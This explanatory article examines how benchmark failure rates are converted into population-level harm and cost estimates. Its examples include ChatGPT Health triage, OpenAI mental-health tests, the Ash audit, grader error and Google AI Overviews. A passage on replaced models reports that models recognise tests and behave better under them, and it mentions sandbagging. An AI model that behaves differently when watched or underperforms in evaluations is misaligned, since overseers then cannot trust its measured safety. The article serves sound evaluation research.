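# Pitfalls in converting AI benchmark findings into population-scale harm and cost estimates

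## The steps between a test result and a damage figure

Companies, researchers and campaign groups test AI models by giving them a fixed set of prompts and counting the bad answers. The resulting percentage gives a legislator or safety manager little idea of how much damage a model does. So people multiply it, usually by a count of users, to get a total such as wrong answers per hour, people harmed per week, or deaths or dollars per year. These totals can be much too high or much too low, because most of what turns a bad answer into harm happens outside the test.

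In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health version of its chatbot. A team at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, tested it on 60 written patient cases, each in 16 variations. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that the tool "under-triaged" more than half of the cases that physicians had judged to be emergencies, meaning that it advised something less urgent than going to the emergency department. The same announcement put the tool's daily users at about 40 million. The under-triage rate, about 52%, applies only to the emergency cases, but a reader who multiplies it by all 40 million users may well conclude that the chatbot misdirects about 21 million people in an emergency every day.

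Almost nothing in the calculation holds up when checked. The 40 million comes from OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), which counts people worldwide who ask ChatGPT as a whole about healthcare on a given day, including those comparing insurance plans or disputing bills. ChatGPT Health was open to only a limited number of users, an OpenAI spokesperson told Medical Economics. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) gives the figure as 40 million US adults.

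The 52% is also uncertain. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, traced it to 33 of 64 responses on four written cases covering two diagnoses (an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes). When they gave the same four cases to six other models, the rate ranged from 17% to 50% depending on the format of the question and answer. Even if the percentage and the user count were exact, the calculation would leave out how many of those users had an emergency, whether they followed the advice, what they would have done without a chatbot, and how much worse the delay made them.

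### What a benchmark reports

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers, so different models can be given the same test. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a simple one, in which the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks, wrote its own reference answers, and scored the replies on five criteria, including factual accuracy and consistency. In a safety benchmark, the items are situations in which a bad response might hurt someone. The result is a benchmark failure rate, which is the share of test prompts on which the model gives a response scored as bad.

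That rate is calculated over prompts that the test's designers chose. The Mount Sinai team spread its 60 cases over 21 medical specialties and every level of urgency, from minor complaints to true emergencies. This is a sensible way to examine a triage tool, but it means the team decided how often emergencies appeared in the test. The rate therefore can't be used to estimate how often they appear in production traffic, the conversations and queries real users have with a deployed system.

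### The full chain

To get from a failure rate to a yearly total of harm, an estimator needs six numbers:

annual harm = number of uses × share of uses in which the situation arises × failure rate in that situation × chance that the user acts on the output × chance that the act causes injury beyond the counterfactual × severity

Each factor applies only to the cases that remain after the earlier factors. For example, the chance of acting applies to users who were in the situation and got the bad answer, and these users may differ a good deal from users in general.

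The number of uses is how many times a year people use the system for the purpose in question. The company that runs the system has the logs, so outsiders depend on what it publishes and on whether it counts messages, conversations or people.

The share of uses in which the situation arises is how often real users are in the position the test prompts describe. The company can estimate it by sampling its own traffic. Independent researchers can use public collections of real chatbot conversations such as WildChat, as *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) does. In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of prompts about self-harm and 4.9% of prompts for hateful content, so the second rate was about twice the first. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common in the real conversations. Yu and colleagues multiplied failure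 rate by prevalence and got roughly 7 queries in 100,000 for hateful content and 1 in 100,000 for self-harm, a ratio of about six to one.

The failure rate is how often the deployed system responds badly in that situation. This is the factor a benchmark can supply, provided its prompts resemble what users type in that situation and the tested model is set up like the one they use.

Researchers have to observe people to measure the chance that a user acts on the output. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) covers an experiment of this kind, in which human participants stood in for the chatbot's ordinary users. One risk was that many laypeople do not know how to draw on a chatbot's medical knowledge. A model that does well when researchers prompt it directly may therefore still leave its users badly informed, while a poor answer may do no harm if the user ignores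 it.

The chance that the act causes injury has to be measured against the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without the AI system. A man who stays at home with chest pain because a chatbot told him to wait belongs in the total only if he would otherwise have gone to hospital and going would have helped. Clinicians and epidemiologists can estimate this with a comparison group. The factor can be negative, because an AI system can also prevent injury. OpenAI tells of a woman in San Francisco whose mother, in Indonesia, suddenly lost vision. The family blamed fatigue, but ChatGPT warned of a possible stroke, and the mother went to hospital. That is one story, chosen by the company that sells the product, but an honest total has to subtract such cases. For deliberate misuse, the comparison is with the tools a wrongdoer already has. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier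 Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a think-tank guide, treats the added risk over those tools as the main thing an evaluation should establish.

Severity is the size of the loss when the harm occurs, measured in deaths, days in hospital or money. Health economists, insurers and courts produce figures for it.

The table below works through the triage example with numbers. A "use" is one person's health questions on one day. Every value except the number of uses and the failure rate is invented for illustration.

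| Factor | Value | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Number of uses | 40 million a day | 14.6 billion a year |
| Share in which the user has an emergency that is not obvious | 1 in 1,000 | 14.6 million |
| Failure rate | 50% | 7.3 million bad answers |
| Chance that the user stays at home because of the answer | 10% | 730,000 |
| Chance of an injury that would not otherwise have happened | 1% | 7,300 injuries |
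| Severity | $100,000 | $730 million |

The simple multiplication gives 21 million a day, or more than 7 billion a year. The table gives 7,300 injuries, and there is no reason to trust that figure either. Lowering the failure rate from 50% to 17%, the full range in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' results, would reduce it only to about 2,500. Lowering the assumed share of hidden emergencies from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, which is no harder to defend, would reduce it to 73. The result therefore depends more on the share of hidden emergencies, which no test of the model can measure, than on the failure rate the benchmark was built to find.

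Leaving a probability out of a product is the same as setting it to 1. Anyone who reads the 21 million as people harmed implicitly assumes that every user is having an emergency, follows the chatbot's advice, and suffers harm they would otherwise have avoided.

Yu and colleagues used a similar calculation to estimate the annual legal bill that a medium-sized platform might face when users trick the model GPT-4 Turbo into infringing copyright. They took a failure rate of 0.6% from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and multiplied it by a 1% share of queries that try to talk the model out of its rules, a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to litigation, 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of about $31,600. The result is roughly $14,000, which they round to an order of magnitude of $10,000 and present as an illustration of the method, not a forecast. They expect the bill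 to be a hundred to a thousand times larger for a platform with a million daily users. Only the failure rate comes from the benchmark; the other four numbers come from conversation logs, litigation records, usage estimates and research on damages. The 1% is the least certain, since it covers attempts to trick the model into anything at all. If one in ten of those attempts concerned copyright, the $14,000 estimate would fall to about $1,400.

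An estimator can also deliberately stop partway along the chain. In another calculation, Yu and colleagues estimate that US teenagers have about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations a month in which they bring up self-injury and get a reply that shows too little empathy or understanding. They state that this figure measures possible exposure, not the number of teenagers harmed. Claiming that 100,000 teenagers were harmed would also require estimates of how likely they were to act on the reply, what would have happened without it, and how severe the harm was. A benchmark doesn't measure any of these.

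### Hazard, exposure and risk

Public health agencies faced this problem with chemicals. Laboratory tests could show that a substance caused tumours in rats, but the agencies had to work out what that meant for a town downwind of a factory. In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council divided the work into four steps, which the National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment* sets out. Hazard identification is determining whether exposure to an agent can raise the incidence of a health condition. Dose-response assessment is determining how the incidence changes with the dose. Exposure assessment is measuring or estimating which people are exposed, how intensely, how often and for how long. Risk characterisation combines exposure with dose-response to estimate how many people will fall ill, and describes the accumulated uncertainty. The US Environmental Protection Agency built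 its framework on these steps.

The scheme rests on a distinction between a hazard, which is something that can cause harm, and risk, which is the chance and extent of harm to people exposed to it. The National Academies' *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) follows a chemical from the factory into the air, then into people's lungs, and finally to a dose in the body. A carcinogen in a sealed drum is a serious hazard but poses almost no risk, because it has not reached anyone.

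A benchmark contributes to hazard identification by showing that a model can produce a certain kind of bad output under certain conditions. If its prompts resemble real traffic, its failure rate also helps with exposure assessment, along with the number of uses and the share of them in which the tested situation arises. The benchmark does not help estimate how users react or what injury results, which correspond roughly to dose-response.

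The 1983 committee saw the same limit in animal tests. Under the usual design, one group of animals got the highest dose it could tolerate, a second group got half of that, and a control group got none. This design gives the best chance of detecting an effect, and the committee observed that such tests were meant to identify hazards, not to trace how risk varies with dose. Benchmark designers do much the same when they pick the prompts most likely to make a model fail. Estimating the risk at everyday doses from the results at high laboratory doses required a mathematical curve, and several curves fitted the same animal data about equally well but gave very different answers at low doses. Even the largest study on record, with 24,000 animals, could measure only the dose that raised tumour incidence by 1%, while regulators often worried about risks as small as 1 in 100,000.

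If anything, benchmarks are weaker evidence of harm than animal tests. The rats developed tumours, whereas a benchmark only records text that no user reads or acts on. A benchmark may be more like the quick laboratory assay that checks whether a chemical causes mutations. The committee thought that such an assay was rarely, if ever, enough by itself to show that a chemical causes cancer.

AI companies often base their safety policies on thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that capabilities are only the source of risk. They calculate risk itself as how often a harmful sequence of events begins, times the probability that it is completed, times the harm that results. This is a shorter form of the chain above, adapted to attackers instead of ordinary users.

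### Why people estimate anyway

Companies and governments have to make decisions that depend on total harm, even if researchers decline to estimate it because so many factors are unmeasured. A company has to decide how much to spend on a safeguard, and a legislature has to decide whether a law is worth its burden. Many governments require a regulatory impact assessment, a formal estimate of the costs and benefits of a proposed rule, before they adopt a major one. The assessment has to include how much harm the rule would prevent, which can't be calculated from a failure rate alone.

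A decision made without an explicit estimate still implies one. Suppose that a safeguard costs $10 million a year. Managers who leave it out for lack of evidence are acting as though it would prevent less than $10 million of harm a year, and installing it would imply the opposite. Either way, nobody else can examine the estimate. The 1983 committee accepted indirect evidence on similar grounds. Researchers had never studied most chemicals in human populations, and the committee did not want people to discover that a new chemical was a powerful carcinogen only years after its release.

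Murray and colleagues add that numbers allow comparison and correction. US aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and no regulator could enforce a limit defined only as "significant" danger. A forecast that AI will multiply cyberattack damage by ten can turn out to be visibly wrong.

There are good objections to publishing a total, and they seem to be reasons to publish its factors too. People repeat a total without its caveats, as they did with the 40 million, and the 1983 committee itself granted that quantitative estimates are not always feasible. If the factors are published, a critic who doubts one of them can replace it and recalculate the total.

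### Harm that the chain leaves out

Leaving a probability out of the chain can only raise the total. Totals can also be too low, usually because the chain follows one route to harm and omits others. The chatbot in the Mount Sinai test missed emergencies, but it also told 64.8% of people in no danger to seek immediate care, according to Digital Health. Needless emergency visits cost money and lengthen the wait for everyone else, and a figure for missed emergencies doesn't include them. It also leaves out the failures of the tool's suicide alerts, which appeared less reliably when a user described a specific plan for self-harm than in some lower-risk cases.

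A benchmark can find only the failures that its designers thought to look for. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and concluded that 81% of them test only for risks that were already known and defined. The chain also requires each harm to involve one user, one output and one injury, and some harms don't fit that pattern. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method covers diffuse effects that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market. An estimator who adds up only the harms that fit the formula counts these effects as zero.

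## What a benchmark failure rate measures

A benchmark supplies only one factor in the estimate, the failure rate, and even that is rarely the number an estimator needs, because the same model fails at different rates on different sets of prompts.

In October 2025 OpenAI published test scores for an updated version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). Automated graders found that 91% of its responses complied with the company's guidelines on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and 92% on a similar set about psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms. The 9% failure rate on suicide and self-harm applies to responses in that difficult test set and doesn't measure the share of suicidal users ChatGPT fails.

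OpenAI warned that the error rates were "not representative of average production traffic". It had "adversarially selected" the examples, picking conversations likely to draw a bad response. It had good reason to choose hard cases, because a test that every model passes can't show whether the next model is better.

By OpenAI's estimate, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the same were true of a chatbot with 100 million weekly users, 150,000 people would have such conversations each week. Applying the 9% failure rate to them gives 13,500 failures, whereas applying it to all users gives 9 million. Even 13,500 is probably too high, since most of these conversations are presumably easier than the ones in the test. A 1% failure rate would give 1,500, but we can't tell from the test whether 1% is right.

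Not every benchmark failure is an injury. OpenAI rated responses on several safety conditions and counted any response that did not fully comply as a failure, so a kind reply that leaves out one recommended step may count the same as a dangerous one. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% use a pass or failure rate as their main or only result. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels, for example by citing earlier research or an industry standard. An estimator who multiplies a failure rate by an average cost per injury assumes that the typical test failure is as serious as the injuries behind the cost figure.

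### Prompts chosen because models fail on them

Outsiders can rarely compare a model's test score with its failure rate in production, because companies seldom publish both. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compares the two for several OpenAI models. The hard test prompts came from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. For the production rates, an automated grader checked responses in about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from March 2026. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

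| Type of bad response | Failure rate on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 responses in production | Test rate divided by production rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,200 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | about 350 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

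The production figures count failures among all responses, including those about recipes and spreadsheets, so part of the gap arises because few people discuss self-harm with a chatbot. Another part arises because the test prompts are unusually hard, and the published figures don't separate the two. When Yu and colleagues multiplied failure rates by the prevalence of each topic, they corrected for rarity but not for difficulty, so their results may still be too high.

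No single factor would convert all the test failure rates in the table to production rates. On the test, violence had 2.5 times the failure rate of sexual content, but in production sexual content was eight times as common as violence. Williams and colleagues tried a separate conversion for each category, fitting a line through the test scores and production rates of three earlier models. For GPT-5.4, this method predicted 0.7 cases of non-violent wrongdoing per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 11.4. An outsider without production data is unlikely to do better.

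Selecting hard prompts usually makes the failure rate higher than in ordinary use, and so does testing a model without its usual safeguards. OpenAI runs its hard-prompt tests without the system-level safeguards that ordinary users encounter. In the safety report for its 2026 model GPT-5.6, OpenAI repeats that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for challenging and representative prompts, and the results for representative prompts are a better starting point for estimating a total.

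Yu and colleagues suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in deployment and adding a safety margin. That is sensible when a test may have missed something, but when a test is built from the cases a model handled worst, the failure rate is more likely to be an upper bound for that kind of request.

### Single turns and repeated attempts

About 68% of the benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review score a model's reply to a single message, but real users continue the conversation. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of one follow-up message. They sent 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to six general-purpose models and to Ash, a chatbot built for mental health, repeating each prompt 100 times. After the first reply they added, "This is for a presentation." In most cases the follow-up increased the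 share of harmful replies. On the self-harm prompts, Kimi K2's share rose from 12.7% to 58.1%, though GPT-5.2's fell from 29% to 23%. A single-turn test will therefore usually understate how often longer conversations go wrong.

Multiplying a failure rate per reply by the number of conversations also gives a total that is much too low. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being bad, about 18% of conversations with 20 replies will contain at least one bad reply.

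Tests of deliberate attacks often produce failure rates that are too high to apply to individual responses. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), standard evaluations let the attacker generate many responses and count a success if a grader flags any of them. With a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts succeed at least once 63% of the time. That 63% is a fair estimate of how likely a persistent attacker is to get through, but multiplying it by the number of queries overstates the number of bad responses by a factor of 63. A test that allows only one attempt understates the persistent attacker's chance of success.

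### Errors by automated graders

Researchers can't read every response in a large test, so they usually have another language model grade them. The grader misses some bad responses and flags some good ones, which gives:

measured rate = true rate × share of bad responses caught + (1 − true rate) × share of good responses wrongly flagged

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that grader errors bias the measured failure rate upward when the true rate is low and downward when it is high. For example, if a grader catches 90% of bad responses and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, a model that fails 0.1% of the time has a measured rate of about 1.1%, about eleven times the true rate. With the same grader, a model that fails 30% of the time has a measured rate of 27.7%. The errors cancel at a true rate of about 9%.

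Researchers can correct the bias by having people label a sample, estimating the grader's two error rates from it, and solving the equation for the true rate. When failures are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in those estimates. In the example, estimating the share of wrongly flagged responses at 1.1% instead of 1% would make the corrected failure rate slightly negative.

Grader errors add up over repeated attempts. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it will report a 63% success rate for 100 attempts against a model that never fails. When *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected for such errors, the measured success of several attacks dropped considerably. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported score had the lowest corrected score. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each harmful request instead of stopping at the first.

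Human graders are also an imperfect standard. In a separate review of more than 1,800 responses from OpenAI's models, clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. If each response had a right label, and clinicians departed from it independently and equally often in each direction, that level of agreement would mean each clinician was wrong 13% to 18% of the time. This is more than the 9% failure rate OpenAI was trying to measure. Real errors are unlikely to fit these assumptions, and some of the disagreement probably concerns responses with no single right label. Either way, the 9% depends a good deal on whose judgement the automated grader was built to copy.

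### Replaced models and recognised tests

A failure rate also goes out of date when the model is updated. On the psychosis and mania test, OpenAI scored the previous version of GPT-5 at 27% compliant, a failure rate of 73%. The update cut that rate to 8%, so anyone still using the old figure would have overstated failures on that test about ninefold.

The improvement in real use was smaller than on the test in two of three categories. OpenAI estimates that non-compliant responses in difficult mental-health conversations fell by 65% in production, compared with 89% on the test. For conversations showing emotional dependence on the chatbot, the reductions were about 80% in production and 94% on the test. For suicide and self-harm, they were 65% in production and 61% on the test. A campaigner who relies on an old score can therefore exaggerate current harm, and a company that relies on its latest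 test gains can exaggerate how much harm it has prevented.

Newer models aren't always safer, so a rate measured on an older model can also be too low for a newer one. In Williams and colleagues' production data, hateful responses fell from 38 per 100,000 with GPT-5.1 to about 18 with GPT-5.2, then rose to 39 with GPT-5.4. For the typical category, rates varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next.

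Models can also behave differently, usually better, when they detect a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from ordinary use. Much of this difference came from obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

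The researchers also found signs that the model thinks about being tested even when nobody asks it to. In tests for deception and for cheating on tasks, between 1.2% and 26.8% of its written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested for its behaviour, compared with 0.018% in production. OpenAI reports elsewhere that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. If a model behaves better because it has detected the test, the measured failure rate will be lower than the rate in ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a related pattern called sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in an evaluation than elsewhere. In a test of dangerous skills, this would make the model look less capable than it is.

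### A test set beside real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues compared test results for Ash with an audit of 20,000 of its real conversations. Before the follow-up, Ash gave harmful replies to the 30 prompts described above 6.2% of the time, compared with 18% to 52% for the general-purpose models. On two other published test sets, which covered plainly unsafe requests and attempts to trick the model, every system scored close to 100%.

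For the audit, an automated grader flagged 800 of the 20,000 conversations as possibly involving suicide or self-injury. Ash's own safety classifier, a separate program that shows users a banner with crisis resources, had already flagged 456 of them. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. In 77 of these, Ash had pointed the user to crisis resources. The other three conversations involved self-injury without suicidal intent, and in one of them Ash recommended a hotline two sessions later.

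Three failures in 20,000 conversations is 0.015%, about 400 times lower than the 6.2% on the test. The two figures measure different things, so this gap does not mean that the test exaggerated the danger 400 times. The test checked the bare model for harmful content across three subjects, while the audit checked the whole product, including its banners, for missing crisis resources. A reply that contained both a hotline number and dangerous advice would have passed the audit. The test's self-harm prompts are the closest match to the audit, and Ash's harmful replies to them went from 0.4% to 10% after the follow-up.

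The failure rate also depends on the denominator. Three failures are 0.015% of all the conversations but 3.8% of the 80 that the classifier missed and the clinicians confirmed as risky. If every conversation the classifier caught also involved a real risk, the product failed in about 0.6% of the risky conversations that the audit found. An estimator has to multiply the 0.6% by the number of risky conversations, but the 0.015% by the number of all conversations, because it already accounts for how rare the risky ones are.

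Four of the study's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the audit covered only users who had agreed to share their data. Still, a company that publishes an audit of real use gives outsiders far more useful information than one that publishes only test scores.

### What zero failures can show

A perfect score can mislead in the opposite direction. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly use a 5% cutoff, which this chance reaches when p is roughly 3/n (the rule of three). For 1,000 tests, that rate is 0.3%, so a model that passed all of them could still fail 3 million times in a billion conversations.

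Stamatis and colleagues applied the rule to a random sample of 600 conversations that clinicians had reviewed without seeing the automated results. They found no case in which a user at risk went without crisis resources, which puts the upper bound at 0.5% of all conversations. But only six of the 600 conversations involved a risk, so the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% among users at risk. The sample therefore supports a low estimate of total failures among Ash's present users, but it would do little to predict what would happen if a hospital gave Ash to patients in crisis.

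The rule of three gives the largest failure rate consistent with a test that found no failures, not the most likely rate. Such a test therefore doesn't justify announcing either 3 million failures or zero. The rule also assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of real use. If the prompts are harder than usual, a clean result suggests that ordinary conversations will fail less often than the bound implies. The test provides no bound for any kind of request that the prompts omit. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, a company would need to test about 3 million prompts drawn at random from real traffic and find no failures.

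### Forecasting the rate in use

Researchers have developed two main ways around these limits. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led from Anthropic, looks for information in tests that produced no failures. A single reply shows only whether the model failed that time, so the study estimates the probability that each prompt will produce the bad response, either by sampling many replies or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words. A prompt that produces the bad response once in 10,000 tries would look harmless in an ordinary test.

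The highest of these probabilities tends to rise as researchers add prompts. If p is the probability for a prompt, −log(−log p) for the riskiest prompts increases roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit a line to the ten riskiest prompts in a small test and extend it. They can then use a test of 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability for the riskiest prompt among 100,000.

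When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are accurate enough to warn a company that a safeguard will probably break, but a harm total based on one could be ten times too high or too low. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the real ones. The experiments used prompts written by a model, and the researchers did not test what happens when real users ask for different things.

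Their method can also forecast the chance of at least one bad response among n queries:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

For a catastrophic response, the probability of at least one failure across many queries may be all that a company needs to know, but it is not a failure rate. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, 3 million queries have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure, but they produce only three failures on average. Multiplying the 95% by a number of users would give a meaningless number.

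Williams and colleagues forecast how often a new model will misbehave by using real conversations that users had with an existing model, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader checks these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the result with the forecast. Because the prompts are real, the new model has fewer clues that it is being tested, and signs of test awareness stayed within 2.6 times their production level.

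They tested the method on several GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next, the forecasts got the direction right in 92% of the cases that could be compared with the hard-prompt tests. The hard-prompt tests got it right in 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

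The method predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while acting as though it had run a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real systems, which they think they can reduce. Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 12 were too low and 7 too high, so totals based on them would more often have understated the problem. Overall, the method did not beat the simplest alternative, which was to assume that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. It did better mainly where behaviour had changed substantially.

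Outside researchers can use a less accurate version of this method with public data. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, the collection that Yu and colleagues also used. The average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. That is surprisingly accurate given that the conversations date from 2023 and 2024. But WildChat's users were also talking to OpenAI models, so the result may not hold for other companies' products.

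Neither version can detect failures too rare to appear in the sample. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million, but it would happen about 100 times in a billion. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the imbalance. This would still miss dangers that arise only from a new model's new capabilities, because users would never have asked the old model for those things.

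## Counting how many people meet the behaviour

Estimating harm from a failure rate in real use also requires knowing how many people encounter the behaviour, and how often. Companies publish large round numbers of users, searches and messages, but multiplying the failure rate by whichever figure is at hand can give a misleading estimate.

In April 2026 the New York Times estimated that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of many search pages, give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The article also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* At the newspaper's request, the start-up Oumi typed the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, into Google and had an AI model grade the resulting Overviews. The share that were correct rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to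 its newer model, Gemini 3.

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, so the sum is:

5 trillion searches × 9% = 450 billion wrong answers a year

450 billion ÷ 8,760 hours = about 51 million an hour

The claim spread quickly and entered a database of AI incidents. Other outlets published different totals from the same test. TechSpot reported more than 57 million inaccurate answers an hour, while Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, calculated 225 billion a year.

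| Published total | Share of searches with an Overview | Share of Overviews that are wrong | Wrong answers an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tens of millions" an hour | 100% | 9% | 51 million |
| 57 million an hour | 100% | 10% | 57 million |
| 225 billion a year | 50% | 9% | 26 million |

TechSpot rounded the error rate up to one in ten. Chandler kept the 9% but assumed that Google shows an Overview on half of all searches, which halves the total. Oumi's test provides no evidence for or against that assumption.

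### How often an Overview appears

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that Overviews appeared for 13.7% of 55,393 trending searches run from a US location in March and April 2026. Applying that share lowers the estimate from 51 million wrong answers an hour to about 7 million.

The 13.7% comes from trending searches, which are not a random sample of what people type, and half of them were about sport. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions but only 9.5% of others. Questions made up less than 8% of the sample but accounted for 36% of its Overviews. If a fifth of real searches are questions, the same two rates give an overall share of about 21%.

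The share is also rising. *Google 從「網路入口」變「終點站」，AI 搜尋繼續改變上網方式* (TechNews, 2026) reports an estimate by the market research firm Similarweb that it rose from 15% to 43% in the year to July 2026. At 43%, the total would be 22 million an hour. *Google AI Overviews now hit 88% of tracked commercial keywords, Semrush finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by October Overviews appeared for 88% of the commercial search terms that one marketing firm follows. Those terms are a selected group, so the figure can't be used as the share of all searches. An estimator needs a share that covers the same month and the same mix of searches as the error rate, and only Google has the logs to supply it.

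When a search returned no Overview, Oumi's software waited a minute and tried again, several times if necessary. This is a reasonable way to collect answers for grading, but it means the test couldn't measure the share of searches that return an Overview. The 91% figure also covers only the Overviews Oumi could assess, which excludes those whose cited passages it couldn't find. The excluded answers may have been better or worse than the rest.

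### SimpleQA questions and ordinary searches

For OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, human trainers wrote questions with a single indisputable answer and kept only those that at least one of four OpenAI models got wrong (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). One question asks for the exact date on which Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* went gold. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up version from Google, counted 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities.

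Selecting questions that models fail should make the error rate higher than in ordinary use, though it is hard to say by how much. The models OpenAI used to select the questions answered from memory, whereas an Overview draws on search results, which may make an obscure date easy to find. In Google's tests, Gemini 3 without the search engine was wrong 28% of the time, about three times as often as the Overviews in Oumi's test. Some coverage cited the 28% alongside the number of searches, although it is not the error rate for Overviews.

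Other features of the test probably make the 9% too low. SimpleQA leaves out questions whose answers change over time, but people often search for news. The New York Times reported that a man in Toronto asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. According to the Overview, there were no credible reports of his death, but an article about it appeared directly below.

Oumi also graded only the answer to the question asked, but an Overview usually contains much more. Xu and colleagues found about 13 factual claims in the average Overview and compared each with the pages the Overview cited. The pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims, didn't mention 7.0%, and conflicted with each other on 1.4%. Some of these discrepancies were not Google's mistakes. For example, weather pages had often changed by the time the researchers fetched them.

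An estimator can't easily convert a rate per claim into a rate per answer. If the 11% of claims with problems had been spread randomly across Overviews, about 22% of Overviews would have had none. The actual share was 42%, because problem claims tend to cluster in the same Overviews.

### Google's objections

A Google spokesperson said that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. Both points are true, but the wrong answers matter less. Wei and colleagues themselves estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. If every faulty question made a correct Overview look wrong, the real error rate would be 6%, and the total would fall from 51 million to 34 million an hour.

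Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of each other on the original benchmark and on Google's cleaned version, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. When Haas and colleagues removed ambiguous questions and corrected the answer key, the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, an earlier model, rose from 54.0% to 58.4%. They then dropped questions that all the leading models could answer to keep the test difficult, and the score fell to 55.6%. The similar final scores therefore hide the effect of the corrections. They also mean that Google's benchmark is no more representative of ordinary searches than OpenAI's.

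Some critics doubted the AI grader instead. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* names it as HallOumi, Oumi's own verification model. But Oumi says that OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether answers were correct, and that a version of HallOumi judged only whether the cited sources supported them. Mistakes by HallOumi would then affect a different finding, that 56% of the correct answers lacked full support in their sources. Oumi's staff checked both graders by hand on small samples, in one case 25 Overviews. Samples this small can't rule out a grader error of several percentage points, which would be a large part of the 9% error rate.

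Google's second objection is the serious one, but it doesn't show that the real error rate is lower. Google could measure that rate by having people grade a random sample of the Overviews it shows, and could publish the result.

### Whether people read and believe the answer

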